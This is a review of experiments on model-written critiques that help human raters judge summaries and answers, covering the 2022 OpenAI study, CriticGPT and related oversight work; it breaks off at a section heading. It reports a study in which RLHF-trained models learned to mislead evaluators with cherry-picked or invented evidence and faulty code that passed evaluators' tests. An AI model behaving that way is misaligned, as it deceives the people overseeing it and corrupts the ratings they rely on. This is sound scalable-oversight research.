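# Human studies of critique assistance for raters of summaries and long-form answers

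## Why raters are shown critiques, and what the experiments measure

Critique assistance is meant to help people judge what AI systems write. A rater (a person whom a developer or researcher pays or recruits to judge a model's output) sees an answer with a few short plain-language comments, called critiques, each pointing out one supposed flaw. The model that writes them is called the critic. The rater can accept a critique, reword it or ignore it. Researchers at OpenAI tested the method on summaries in 2022, and researchers at Google DeepMind tested related kinds of help on the fact-checking of AI answers in 2025. It is hard to settle whether such help makes raters better, because a rater can do better by one measure and worse by another.

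### How ratings shape a model

Developers use ratings both to test models and to train them. To test models, they have raters score a sample of answers and then compare the average scores. Training is more complex. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits it into two steps: learning from people's feedback what they want, and then training a system to achieve it.

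Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, followed a recipe of this kind for summaries. Raters wrote example summaries, and a language model learned to imitate them. The model then produced two summaries of the same text, and a rater chose the better one. From many such choices the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the log odds that a rater would prefer one summary to another. If the reward model gives summaries A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual form of that prediction is

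log [ P(rater prefers A) / P(rater prefers B) ] = r(A) − r(B)

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the summarizing model so that its output received high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Raters see only a small part of what a model writes during such training, and the reward model scores the rest. The reward model learned what makes a good summary only from the examples and the raters' choices.

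Suppose summaries A and B are identical except that A contains a false date that no rater notices. Raters pick each summary half the time, so the log odds are zero and the reward model learns to score the two equally. But two summaries rarely differ in only one way. If the false date makes A look more specific, raters will tend to prefer A, the reward model will score it higher, and training will push the summarization model towards more summaries like it.

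Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that raters' occasional carelessness is noise, which disappears with enough data. Errors that nearly all raters overlook do not average out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language account of the same study, raises the worry that models could learn to produce text that looks good but has errors "we systematically fail to notice".

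There is some direct evidence that this can happen. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a close imitation of it, and had people judge the models' output before and after training. The models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The models also wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators approved 41.0% of answers before training and 65.1% after it on questions that the model got wrong both times. The trained models had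 learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests the evaluators thought of.

In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They had seen their evaluators rely on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The time limits were also tight. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real under these conditions, but not how often it operates in commercial training.

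### Checking a flaw instead of finding it

One remedy is to have several experts judge every answer with no time limit. Wen and colleagues treat this as the ideal but rule it out as too expensive at the scale of training. The general problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge directly is called scalable oversight. Critiques are meant to make judging easier, on the assumption that checking a flaw someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it unaided. Saunders and colleagues compare this to programming, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

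In one example from the study, a rater deliberately wrote a misleading summary of what happened to Yafa, a character in a story, in the winter of 1990. The summary said that Israeli soldiers came to take her mother. The critic's objection was that the soldiers had taken her father. Without that critique, a rater has to check every detail of the summary against the story, and the texts in this experiment ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. The critique narrows this to one question, whom the soldiers took, and the rater can stop reading on finding the answer.

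In the Yafa example, the rater who worked without critiques also caught the error, called it "major" and gave the summary 5 out of 7. The rater who saw the critique adopted it and called the flaw "critical", but gave the summary 7 out of 7, the mark for a perfect answer, presumably by mistake. Still, noticing a flaw and lowering the score for it are separate acts, so an experiment that records only one can miss a change in the other.

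Omissions are harder to check than errors of fact. For the honest summary of the same story, both raters objected that it left out how Yafa ran upstairs for her father's gloves. Anyone can confirm from the story that she did, but raters have to judge whether a short summary should mention it. The unassisted rater graded the omission "minor", while the assisted one graded it "medium". Saunders and colleagues also concede that some tasks may have no easier checking task. For example, a critique of a plan to solve climate change may raise an economic question as hard as the plan.

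The idea of using models to help people judge models is older than these experiments. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, a model that people have trained on an easier task helps them judge the next model's work on a harder one. In debate, the proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two models argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. (Debate remains under test: in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.)

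Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, and it makes the role of a critique quite exact. Write q for the question, x for the answer, and H for the human's yes-or-no verdict. Ordinary rating asks for an answer that the human accepts:

∃x H(q, x)

Add a critic that produces an objection y, and the requirement becomes an answer that the human still accepts whatever the objection:

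∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In the second formula, the human only has to decide whether each objection holds, rather than search the whole answer for flaws. In theory, this lets the human judge answers to harder questions. It assumes that the critic raises a damaging objection whenever one exists and that the human judges objections correctly. Real critics and raters may not do so, which is why experiments are needed.

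### Two precursors

Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tested a different kind of help in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*. They gave crowdworkers 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and asked them to rate each claim true, false or in between and justify the verdict in at least 20 words. Workers had either a search bar alone or a search bar and a brief to read first. The most successful type of brief broke the claim into questions and answered them from the web. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, it explained what Social Security is, when Roosevelt put it in place and who devised it.

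Briefs of this type raised the workers' accuracy by 10%, measured against the professionals' verdicts, and briefs in general cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. A brief that consisted of one relevant Wikipedia passage did not improve accuracy, so the form of the help mattered. Human-written briefs worked best, though their writers had the advantage of reading the professionals' published account of each check before choosing the questions. About 45% of the workers who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it.

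Wu and colleagues, whose training recipe appears above, faced the supervision problem with novels, since few raters can read a whole book to judge one summary of it. They cut each book into chunks, had a model summarize every chunk, and then had it summarize the summaries, level by level, until one summary covered the whole book. At the upper levels, a rater who had not read the book compared two candidate summaries by looking at the summaries one level down. The researchers estimated that having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. However, a rater at the top level sees only what the lower summaries kept. If a chunk's summary omits a murder, nothing the rater reads will show that it is missing. The main result was a model that could summarize whole books, about 5% of them as well as a person, rather than a comparison of raters with and without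 help.

Briefs and chapter summaries give raters background. A critique is a claim that something is wrong with the answer, and that claim may be false. It may therefore help a rater more than background does, but it may also be more likely to mislead them.

### The basic experiment and its five outcomes

In the basic experiment, assisted raters judge a set of answers with model-written critiques, and unassisted raters judge the same answers without them. Both groups get the same source texts and instructions, so over enough answers and raters, a difference between the groups reflects the critiques. Nobody should judge the same text in both conditions, since a rater who has already found a flaw will know where to look. Saunders and colleagues used this design and found that assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws.

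The simplest outcome to record is flaws found, the number of separate critiques a rater submits for an answer, including any adopted from the critic. A higher count may mean that the rater caught more flaws, or that the rater accepted trivial or false critiques because they were on the screen.

Experiments therefore also measure the share of critiques that are valid. A designated judge reads the raters' critiques and decides which ones name a real flaw. If the flaw was planted, meaning someone put it in the answer on purpose, that person can be the judge. Multiplying the number of critiques by the valid share gives the number of valid critiques per answer, which is often more informative than either figure alone. This number still gives a wrong parent and a missing pair of gloves equal weight, so Saunders and colleagues also had raters grade severity.

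Fan and colleagues measured the time from when the task loaded until the worker submitted a verdict and an explanation. A rater who reports more flaws has more to write, so even when total times are equal, that rater may have read faster.

The overall rating is a single score for the whole answer, on a scale of 1 to 7 in the OpenAI study. It is the closest of the five outcomes to what a reward model learns from. If ratings fall when raters see critiques, the raters may have understood the answers better, or reading a list of complaints may have made them too negative about answers that deserved higher ratings.

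Researchers can decide between those readings only by measuring accuracy. This requires a reference label, a verdict that they treat as correct and compare with the rater's. Fan and colleagues took their labels from professional fact-checkers, and Wen and colleagues used passage questions whose answers had been settled by three to five people without a time limit. Summaries seldom come with reference labels, and Saunders and colleagues list this lack among their study's limitations. Accuracy is therefore the hardest outcome to measure for summaries, though it bears most directly on supervision.

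An invented example shows how far the five can diverge. A newspaper reports that a burst pipe flooded a town library in March, that staff moved 2,000 books to a school, and that the library reopened in June except for the children's room, which stayed shut until autumn. It also mentions a storm that week on the other side of town. The summary reads: "A burst pipe flooded the library in March. Staff moved books to a school, and the library reopened in June." Raters must list the summary's flaws, give it a mark out of 7, and decide whether it misstates anything. Careful readers with unlimited time agree that it misstates nothing, so the reference label is "accurate".

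The unassisted rater reads the whole report and objects only that the summary leaves out the number of books. The assisted rater sees three critiques: the summary leaves out the number of books, it leaves out the children's room, and it gives the wrong cause for the flood, which was the storm. This rater glances at the report, spots the word "storm", and accepts all three.

| Outcome | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater |
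|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 1 | 3 |
| Valid critiques | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Time | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Overall rating | 6 out of 7 | 3 out of 7 |
| Verdict | accurate (right) | inaccurate (wrong) |

With help, the rater listed three times as many flaws, made twice as many valid critiques, and took a third less time. But the rater reached the wrong verdict, and a reward model trained on the mark of 3 would learn to penalize a truthful summary. This is over-reliance, which means doing worse with help than without it on a case where the assistant is wrong. If the researchers had recorded only the number of flaws and the time taken, they would have counted this rater as a success.

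## The 2022 experiment on ordinary summaries: flaws found and time taken

The 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues is the founding experiment on critique assistance. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, and named the 2022 study as their closest predecessor. The 2022 study used models of the same type as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. These models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how good a critic can be today, but they still show what happens when raters work from a list of possible flaws.

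The raters listed flaws in topic-based summaries, which cover only what a text says about one named topic, such as the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to choose between two summaries, which is closer to what training a reward model requires, but found that harder to work with. They switched to listing flaws partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure on that task.

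### Training the critic

The researchers hired raters to write more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They asked for questions that a keyword search could not answer. Raters usually also included one question on a topic that the passage did not cover, for which the correct summary is empty.

Raters produced the training data in three rounds. In the first, they wrote summaries, and a language model learned to imitate them. In the second, they read the model's own summaries and wrote critiques of them, roughly in order of importance. Each critique had to be specific and stick to one issue, which ruled out comments like "This answer could be better." In the third, the model generated 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and raters marked which were valid and helpful. The final training set for topic-based summaries included 15,277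 human-written critiques and 41,724 judgements of helpfulness.

The critic was trained by supervised learning to imitate critiques that people had written, given a passage, a question and a summary. Training did not use reinforcement learning, so nothing rewarded the critic for persuading raters or for finding flaws they had missed. Saunders and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the critic would produce a critique that no rater would have written. Its training data came from the same pool of raters that it later assisted, so it could remind a rater of something a colleague might have noticed. They therefore describe the experiment as a way of getting raters to be more careful.

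The researchers trained a single model to both summarize and critique. They wanted the critic to have the same abilities as the summarizer, so that it could find any mistake the summarizer could in some sense recognize.

The same model also learned to predict the raters' judgements of helpfulness. Given a critique, it assigns one probability to the answer "Yes, this is valid and helpful" and another to "No". The helpfulness score is

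helpfulness score = P(Yes) / [ P(Yes) + P(No) ]

A score of 0.9 is the model's prediction that a rater will accept the critique, not a measure of how serious the flaw is. A critique that points out a misspelled word can score higher than one that points out an omitted death, if raters reliably agree that the word is misspelled.

The critic also produced a complaint even about a perfect summary, because the prompt for a critique always stated that the summary had a flaw. The model could separately estimate whether a summary had any flaws, and the researchers note that this estimate could be used to decide whether to ask for critiques. In the experiment, however, assisted raters saw critiques with every summary.

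### What the raters did

The researchers chose long passages because they expected assistance to make more difference on them. The passages were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words each, longer than those the critic had trained on, but the researchers noticed no decline in the quality of its critiques.

Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, a rater wrote an honest one, and the same rater wrote a misleading one with a planted flaw meant to be hard to detect. Raters judged each summary with and without critiques, which made six conditions. Each condition had a different rater, and none of the six had seen the passage before.

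All raters had the same instructions, which were to write as many different critiques as they could think of but read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit, and the researchers told them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. Raters gave each critique a severity and a category, and also rated the summary as a whole.

For the assisted raters, the critic generated eight critiques of each summary, each at a different temperature (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1). At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The software removed duplicates, sorted the remaining critiques by helpfulness score and showed the scores to the rater. A "use" button copied a critique into the rater's form, where the rater could edit it before submitting.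 Raters could also ignore the list and write their own critiques.

Removing duplicates still left critiques that made the same point. In a related test of the critic, a summary about the family of a woman named Noël Oakeshott said that she had four children. Four of the eight critiques faulted the summary, in slightly different words, for leaving out the children's names, and two more faulted it for not specifying how many were sons and how many were daughters. The four critiques about names all scored between 0.93 and 0.95, so a list sorted by score would have opened with the same point four times. Eight critiques may therefore contain only three or four separate ideas.

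### Half as many flaws again

Assistance increased the number of critiques by about 50% overall, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. (In its announcement, OpenAI gives the 50% figure for model-written summaries only, while the paper gives it for model-written and human-written ones together.) Unassisted raters found at least one flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries, and assisted raters did so in 78%. Assisted raters also gave those summaries lower marks.

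For every 100 critiques that unassisted raters submitted, assisted raters submitted about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the critic and 50 were their own. Assisted raters apparently wrote only about half as many critiques themselves as unassisted raters did. The totals fit two explanations. The critic may have already listed what they would have written, or they may have stopped looking sooner, since the instructions told them to read no more than necessary.

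Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took. The wording may have been good enough to submit, or raters may not have examined it closely. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave code reviewers a form already filled with CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded it. But those reviewers had to delete any bad comments, whereas the 2022 raters had to choose to adopt a critique, so a careless rater who did nothing would have submitted nothing. Even when offered eight critiques, the 2022 raters submitted only one or two per summary on average. They were clearly choosing, though the lists were so repetitive that some of that choosing was just picking one version of a complaint.

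Raters graded each critique as minor, medium, major or critical. The researchers intended each grade to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw would count about as much as eight minor ones. Raters also sorted critiques into four categories: coverage (the summary leaves out relevant information), accuracy (it states something wrong), coherence (it is confusing or badly written) and other.

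Assisted raters submitted more critiques at every level of severity and in every category. Critiques of minor flaws increased the most, with smaller increases for major and critical ones. Among the categories, critiques of coverage increased the most, while critiques of accuracy increased modestly. Most of the critic's own critiques also concerned coverage. This would be expected of a critic that must always object to something, because every summary leaves something out and naming an omission is easier than finding a false statement. For training a model not to mislead people, the smaller increases in critiques of major flaws and inaccuracies probably matter more than the large increase in critiques of minor omissions.

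### Four critiques or eight

Before the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues compared raters given four critiques, eight critiques or no assistance. The last column below gives each group's productivity, which is the average number of critiques divided by the average time.

| Critiques shown | Critiques found per summary | Minutes per summary | Critiques found per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
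| None | 0.74 | 6.27 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 | 2.1 |

With eight critiques, raters found 77% more flaws than without help, in almost exactly the same time. With four, they found 43% more and may have been slightly faster, though the differences in time are about as large as the margin of error. The first four critiques helped raters find 0.32 more flaws per summary, and the next four added nearly as many, 0.25, which is somewhat surprising because the critiques were often repetitive. The researchers used eight in the main experiment.

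The 77% gain is well above the 50% gain in the main experiment, and Saunders and colleagues do not explain the gap. The test came earlier in the project, so the critic, the summaries and the raters' experience may all have been different. The percentage also depends heavily on the low starting point. If the unassisted raters had found 0.87 flaws per summary instead of 0.74, or about one more flaw in every eight summaries, the same 1.31 with assistance would have been a gain of 50%. Sampling error could explain much of a difference that small. The main experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect, while the earlier test is more useful for comparing four critiques with eight, because those two groups worked at the same stage.

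### Where the time went

In the main experiment, too, assistance made little difference to the total time. Assisted raters took slightly longer, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took account of how many critiques each rater submitted. Each additional critique went with about one additional minute. (They left out any time longer than an hour, since the rater had probably taken a break or the timer had failed.)

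The extra minute per critique is a correlation, and adding a critique may not itself take a minute. A bad summary gives a rater more to write about and may also take longer to understand. Adjusting for the number of critiques can also mislead, because assistance increases that number. An unassisted rater who found three flaws was probably working harder, or looking at a worse summary, than an assisted rater who found three, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of assistance on speed.

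Still, raters seem to have spent their time differently. In the earlier test, raters with eight critiques submitted 0.57 more critiques per summary than unassisted raters. At a minute each, these should have added about half a minute, but the total time did not change. The raters probably saved that half-minute on reading and searching, unless pressing the "use" button took much less than a minute.

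A former colleague of the OpenAI team, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, thought the assistance was "a little bit helpful" and found the control for time unsatisfying. He did not say why, but one difficulty is that raters decided for themselves when to stop, so the researchers did not hold time constant. Unassisted raters might have found more flaws if they had been paid to look for another three minutes. A cleaner test would give both groups a fixed number of minutes, or measure how much extra time unassisted raters need to match the assisted ones.

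Saunders and colleagues saw no great speed-up, which they attribute to the task being short, at up to around ten minutes. They did see one in their first attempt at an experiment, where raters compared summaries. This makes sense because raters choosing the better of two summaries, unlike those listing every flaw, can stop as soon as one critique settles the choice.

To help raters find the text that a critique was about, the researchers retrained the model to support each critique with quotations from the passage or the summary. Clicking on a critique highlighted its quotations, and buttons scrolled to them. The quotations did not help raters find more flaws, but they saved raters a little under a minute.

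The researchers then replaced the model's quotations with a simpler method, in which software highlighted the longest run of characters that the critique and the text had in common. If a critique said that a summary of an article on earthquakes "should mention the failure of the Parkfield prediction experiment", the software might highlight "Parkfield prediction experiment" in the article. This saved almost as much time as the model's quotations. Most of the benefit therefore came from not having to scroll through several pages to find a passage, and hardly any of it required a model that could choose good evidence. Experiments that find that a critic saves time should check how much of the saving comes from interface features such as highlighting.

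### Better evaluation or more nit-picking

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques raters found with assistance were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky". They published randomly chosen examples from the experiment, which include both useful critiques and quibbles.

One passage was a story in which the narrator finds a coworker, Mike, dead on the ground. An honest human-written summary said that the narrator was looking for Mike "at the court". The unassisted rater found nothing wrong. The assisted rater caught a small factual error by adopting a critique saying that the two men worked at a golf course, not a court.

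For the question about the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities, the model's summary listed the annual budget, taxation, customs and several other duties. Again the unassisted rater found nothing wrong. The assisted rater adopted the critique that the summary did not call the Treasury the island government's finance department, and graded this omission "medium". But the question asked about responsibilities, and being the finance department is not one. The rater could see the critic's own score for this critique, which was only 0.17.

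Assisted raters sometimes reported both an important flaw and a nit-pick in the same summary. One question asked what a story said about a blonde woman in an elevator and an old man. The unassisted rater found no flaws in the model's summary, and the assisted rater listed four. One was that the summary didn't mention that the two were old acquaintances, which seems central to the scene. Another was that the woman's appearance was irrelevant, although the question asked about her. The rater graded both flaws "medium". Severity grades are supposed to separate important flaws from trivial ones, but they cannot fully correct for nit-picking because the rater who accepts a critique also grades its severity.

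Part of the problem is that nobody had defined how much a good summary should include. The commentator on the Alignment Forum raised this about a summary of a 1997 cricket tournament. The summary named the tournament, the place and the three teams, and the critic faulted it for not mentioning the winners. The question asked only for the main context of the text, and each added detail makes a summary longer, though a reader might well want to know who won. Without a rule for weighing detail against length, a rater can defend almost any complaint about an omission.

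When two raters compared the same critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was no more often than when they compared summaries. The case for critiques assumes that a critique is easier to judge than a whole summary. This result does not support that assumption, but it does not refute it either, because two critiques can both be clearly valid and differ only in importance, which is a matter of taste.

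Some nitpicking may be worth tolerating. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic can help even if some of its critiques are invalid, as long as there are not so many that they waste the raters' time. McAleese and colleagues later measured this trade-off directly for code by having reviewers score critiques for the bugs they caught and for any nitpicks or invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT filtered out some of these faults, so their reviews had fewer than CriticGPT's alone, but more than the reviews people wrote without it.

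For a critic that helps working programmers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose fewer and more reliable comments. They express the value of showing a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a critique of a summary has a 70% chance of being correct, that checking it takes 1 unit of effort, and that a false alarm wastes another 4. If the flaw is serious and catching it saves 10 units, the critique saves 0.7 × 10 − 1 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.8 units on average. If the flaw is trivial and catching it saves 1 unit, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −1.5, so the critique does harm on average even though it is usually right.

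Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automatic checks that only help to train a model than from checks that people have to read. Critiques shown to raters fall between these two cases. The raters' judgements train a model, which favors catching as many flaws as possible, but a person still has to check each critique and may be misled by it. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms would be best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of ratings for each balance and train a model on each set, which they consider too expensive.

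## The test with deliberately planted flaws

The extra critiques that assisted raters submitted may have included many false ones that they accepted by mistake. Saunders and colleagues saw that this could undermine their main result, and that having someone else check the critiques would not fully solve the problem, because a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a bad one. They needed summaries with known flaws. The misleading summaries in their experiment qualified because the raters who wrote them knew what was wrong with them.

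### Writing the flaws and checking the critiques

The instructions asked for misleading summaries with severe flaws. The summaries had to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to recognize as wrong. Some were to contradict a detail that was hard to find in the passage or only implied by it. Others were to leave out something important that a reader could easily overlook. Each writer then wrote the critique that a rater ought to make, which the researchers called the intended critique. There was usually just one per summary.

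One passage described Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The author's honest summary mentioned criminal offenses and "the police service and ministry staff". For the misleading version, the author changed only "police service", replacing it with "judges". The intended critique was that the passage gives the ministry no jurisdiction over judges. The unassisted rater missed this and objected that the summary left out some of the ministry's responsibilities. The assisted rater adopted a critique that identified the false claim about judges. Both gave the summary 5 out of 7.

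After other raters had critiqued the misleading summaries, the researchers checked whether anyone had made the intended critique and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. They assumed that the intended critiques were valid.

The test therefore measures both recall, the share of known flaws that raters find, and precision, the share of their critiques that are valid. Planted flaws alone can measure only recall, so *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, measured the two separately. For recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the system found 60.0% of them. For precision, people examined 316 possible mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 randomly chosen papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). In the 2022 test, the person who wrote each misleading summary supplied the judgements for both measures.

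### More real flaws and more false alarms

| Outcome | Unassisted raters | Assisted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Assisted raters found the planted flaw two-thirds more often than unassisted raters. (The paper's introduction says 50% more often, which does not match its own percentages.) Recall alone would not prove much, because a rater who accepted every critique on the screen would also catch any planted flaw the critic had named. But that rater would accept many false critiques too, which would lower the share of critiques that were valid. That share fell by only two percentage points, so assisted raters were evidently telling good critiques from bad ones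 about as well as unassisted raters did when writing their own.

The last row of the table does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the other figures. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives the total number of critiques, and subtracting the valid ones leaves the invalid ones:

unassisted: 0.62 / 0.73 ≈ 0.85 critiques, of which 0.85 − 0.62 = 0.23 were invalid

assisted: 0.96 / 0.71 ≈ 1.35 critiques, of which 1.35 − 0.96 = 0.39 were invalid

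Across 100 summaries, assistance added about 34 valid critiques (a 55% increase) and 16 invalid ones (an increase of about 70%). Saunders and colleagues are right that the valid share did not appreciably decrease, but the total number of critiques grew, so there were still more invalid critiques.

Those false alarms do little damage when the summary is misleading, because it deserves a low mark anyway, but a false alarm about a good summary could lower a mark that ought to be high. The test checked only critiques of misleading summaries, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the honest summaries or the model's own. That rate could well be higher, because the critic also produced complaints about good summaries, which have fewer real flaws to find.

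Assistance added 0.34 valid critiques per summary. If each summary had one planted flaw, finding it more often accounts for 0.18 of these. Novel critiques account for another 0.06, a difference no larger than its margin of error. The paper does not define "novel", but it presumably means that the critique named a real flaw the summary's author had not written down. Much of the remaining 0.10 or so may be repetition. For example, one misleading summary of the story about Mike, the coworker found dead, said that he hides in the woods to urinate and left out his death. The author's single intended critique covered both errors, but both the assisted and the unassisted rater submitted a separate critique for each. So assistance mostly helped raters find the planted flaws, and it led them to few that the authors did not know about.

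### The flaws that assisted raters missed

Raters missed the planted flaw 55% of the time, even with help, no deadline and an instruction to be thorough. Some may have stopped too early, and others may have thought they were finished.

A rater may miss a flaw because the critic never named it or because the rater passed over a critique that did. Saunders and colleagues do not report how many misses had each cause, but they published the critiques that raters saw and those that raters submitted, so another researcher could work this out. The breakdown matters because the first problem calls for a better critic, while the second calls for a better way of presenting critiques or more careful raters.

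Both raters missed the planted omission in the misleading summary about the Isle of Man Treasury. The honest summary ended with a sentence saying that the division handles almost 50 responsibilities. The misleading version left out only that sentence, which made the duties it listed seem to be the whole job. The unassisted rater objected to an unnecessary sentence about the number of customs employees. The assisted rater adopted a critique that the Treasury is not the same as its customs division, although the critic had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.04.

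Nothing in that summary looks wrong, so a rater can find the flaw only by reading the passage and asking what the summary should have included. Much newer systems also have trouble with this kind of flaw. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Omissions were the 2022 critic's most common criticism, but finding something a summary left out is much easier than finding the one omission that matters.

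### The author as judge

The writer of a misleading summary knows the passage and exactly what is wrong with the summary, so they are a well-informed judge of it. They are not necessarily neutral, because most of the summary could be text they wrote in good faith for the honest version.

In one case, the author took an honest summary of the character of Andrew Birkin and added that he had moved into a silver bus. The assisted rater caught this by adopting one of the critic's suggestions. The rater also complained that the last sentence was irrelevant and that the passage did not discuss Birkin's creative capacity. Both complaints were about sentences that were also in the honest summary, so the author had to judge objections to honest work. An author who thought the sentences were fine when writing them would probably reject such objections, so an outsider might have accepted some of the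 critiques that were counted as invalid.

The author also had to decide how closely a critique had to match the intended one. The unassisted rater of the Birkin summary wrote only that it "misconstrues certain details of the text", which only a generous author might count as finding the flaw about the silver bus. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

McAleese and colleagues found direct evidence of bias in a similar situation. Their raters inserted a bug into a program, described it, and then rated that description alongside critiques from models. They typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did. For the final evaluation, the researchers therefore had nobody rate their own critiques, and raters did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The conflict of interest in the 2022 test was milder, because the summary writers were judging other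 people's critiques of their summaries, but that test still relied on the writers' word that the intended critiques were valid.

A bias that affects both groups equally would change the percentages but leave the difference between assisted and unassisted raters roughly the same. To distort the comparison much, the authors would have to treat the two groups' critiques differently, which they could do if they knew or guessed which raters had help. Saunders and colleagues do not say whether the authors knew. If they did not, the wording may have given them a clue, since raters usually submitted the critic's text unedited. But the clue would have been unreliable, because the critic was trained on critiques from the same pool of raters, and phrases such as "The response misses to mention" appear in critiques by both the critic and unassisted raters.

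The direction of such a bias is also unclear. An author might reject model critiques too readily out of distrust, or accept too many because they seemed well written. A second judge who did not know which raters had assistance would remove much of the doubt, and someone could still run that check with the published data.

### What planted flaws can stand in for

The former colleague of the OpenAI team who discussed the study on the Alignment Forum thought this was its cleanest evaluation. Ideally, he wrote, the researchers would have measured how much critiques improved the speed and accuracy of people's judgements, using the verdicts of other people who had read the text carefully. But the effects were small, and a clear result would have taken an enormous amount of human time. With a planted flaw, the researchers only had to check whether the rater had found it. He expected critiques to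 help in much the same way with errors that models make on their own, though this would be much harder to measure.

His reservation about the control for time applied to this test in particular. Assisted raters found more planted flaws in a similar amount of time, but raters in both groups decided for themselves when to stop.

McAleese and colleagues had similar reasons for planting bugs in code. Raters may be unable to check an obscure complaint and may not notice when a critique misses something important. Many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, so critiques of them reveal little. When raters had a description of a known bug, they agreed more often about which critique was better.

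The drawback is that a person's idea of a subtle error may differ from the errors a model makes. OpenAI described the planted flaws as "important yet subtle", but two of the ten misleading summaries that Saunders and colleagues published as examples consisted of the words "No answer", on topics that the passage did cover. The unassisted raters caught both. (The ten are a random selection from cases where every assisted rater had used at least one of the critic's suggestions, so they probably make assistance look more successful than it was.)

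The mismatch can also affect how a critic learns. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on programs with inserted bugs. Without the search procedure they later added to lengthen its critiques, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A critic can therefore do well on planted flaws and still miss common natural ones.

The comparison set of natural bugs contained only errors that a rater had already noticed during ordinary work, and these were easier for people to catch than the inserted bugs. Neither set contained the natural errors that raters overlook, which are the ones they most need help with.

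The training experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest how quickly such errors can accumulate. Their evaluators wrongly judged 42.9% of the model's answers to questions about passages before the model was trained, and 58.5% after it was trained with a reward model built for that task. For programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Someone who plants a flaw has to guess what other people will overlook, while training reinforces whatever errors the raters miss. In the 2022 experiment, people wrote the planted flaws, and the model that wrote its own summaries had only learned to imitate people, so the experiment did not test critiques against errors reinforced by training.

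McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing overlooked errors when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". People then reviewed the answers CriticGPT had flagged, with its critiques in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap may reflect the choice of answers, since the 24% covers only those that CriticGPT had flagged. Because nobody had planted the errors, the researchers also could not tell how often reviewers had seen a real flaw and how often they had accepted a false critique.

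## Whether assisted raters judge more accurately

A rater who has listed a summary's flaws still has to judge the summary's overall quality. Reward models learn from these overall judgments, so critiques improve training only if they make those judgments more accurate.

### Lower marks

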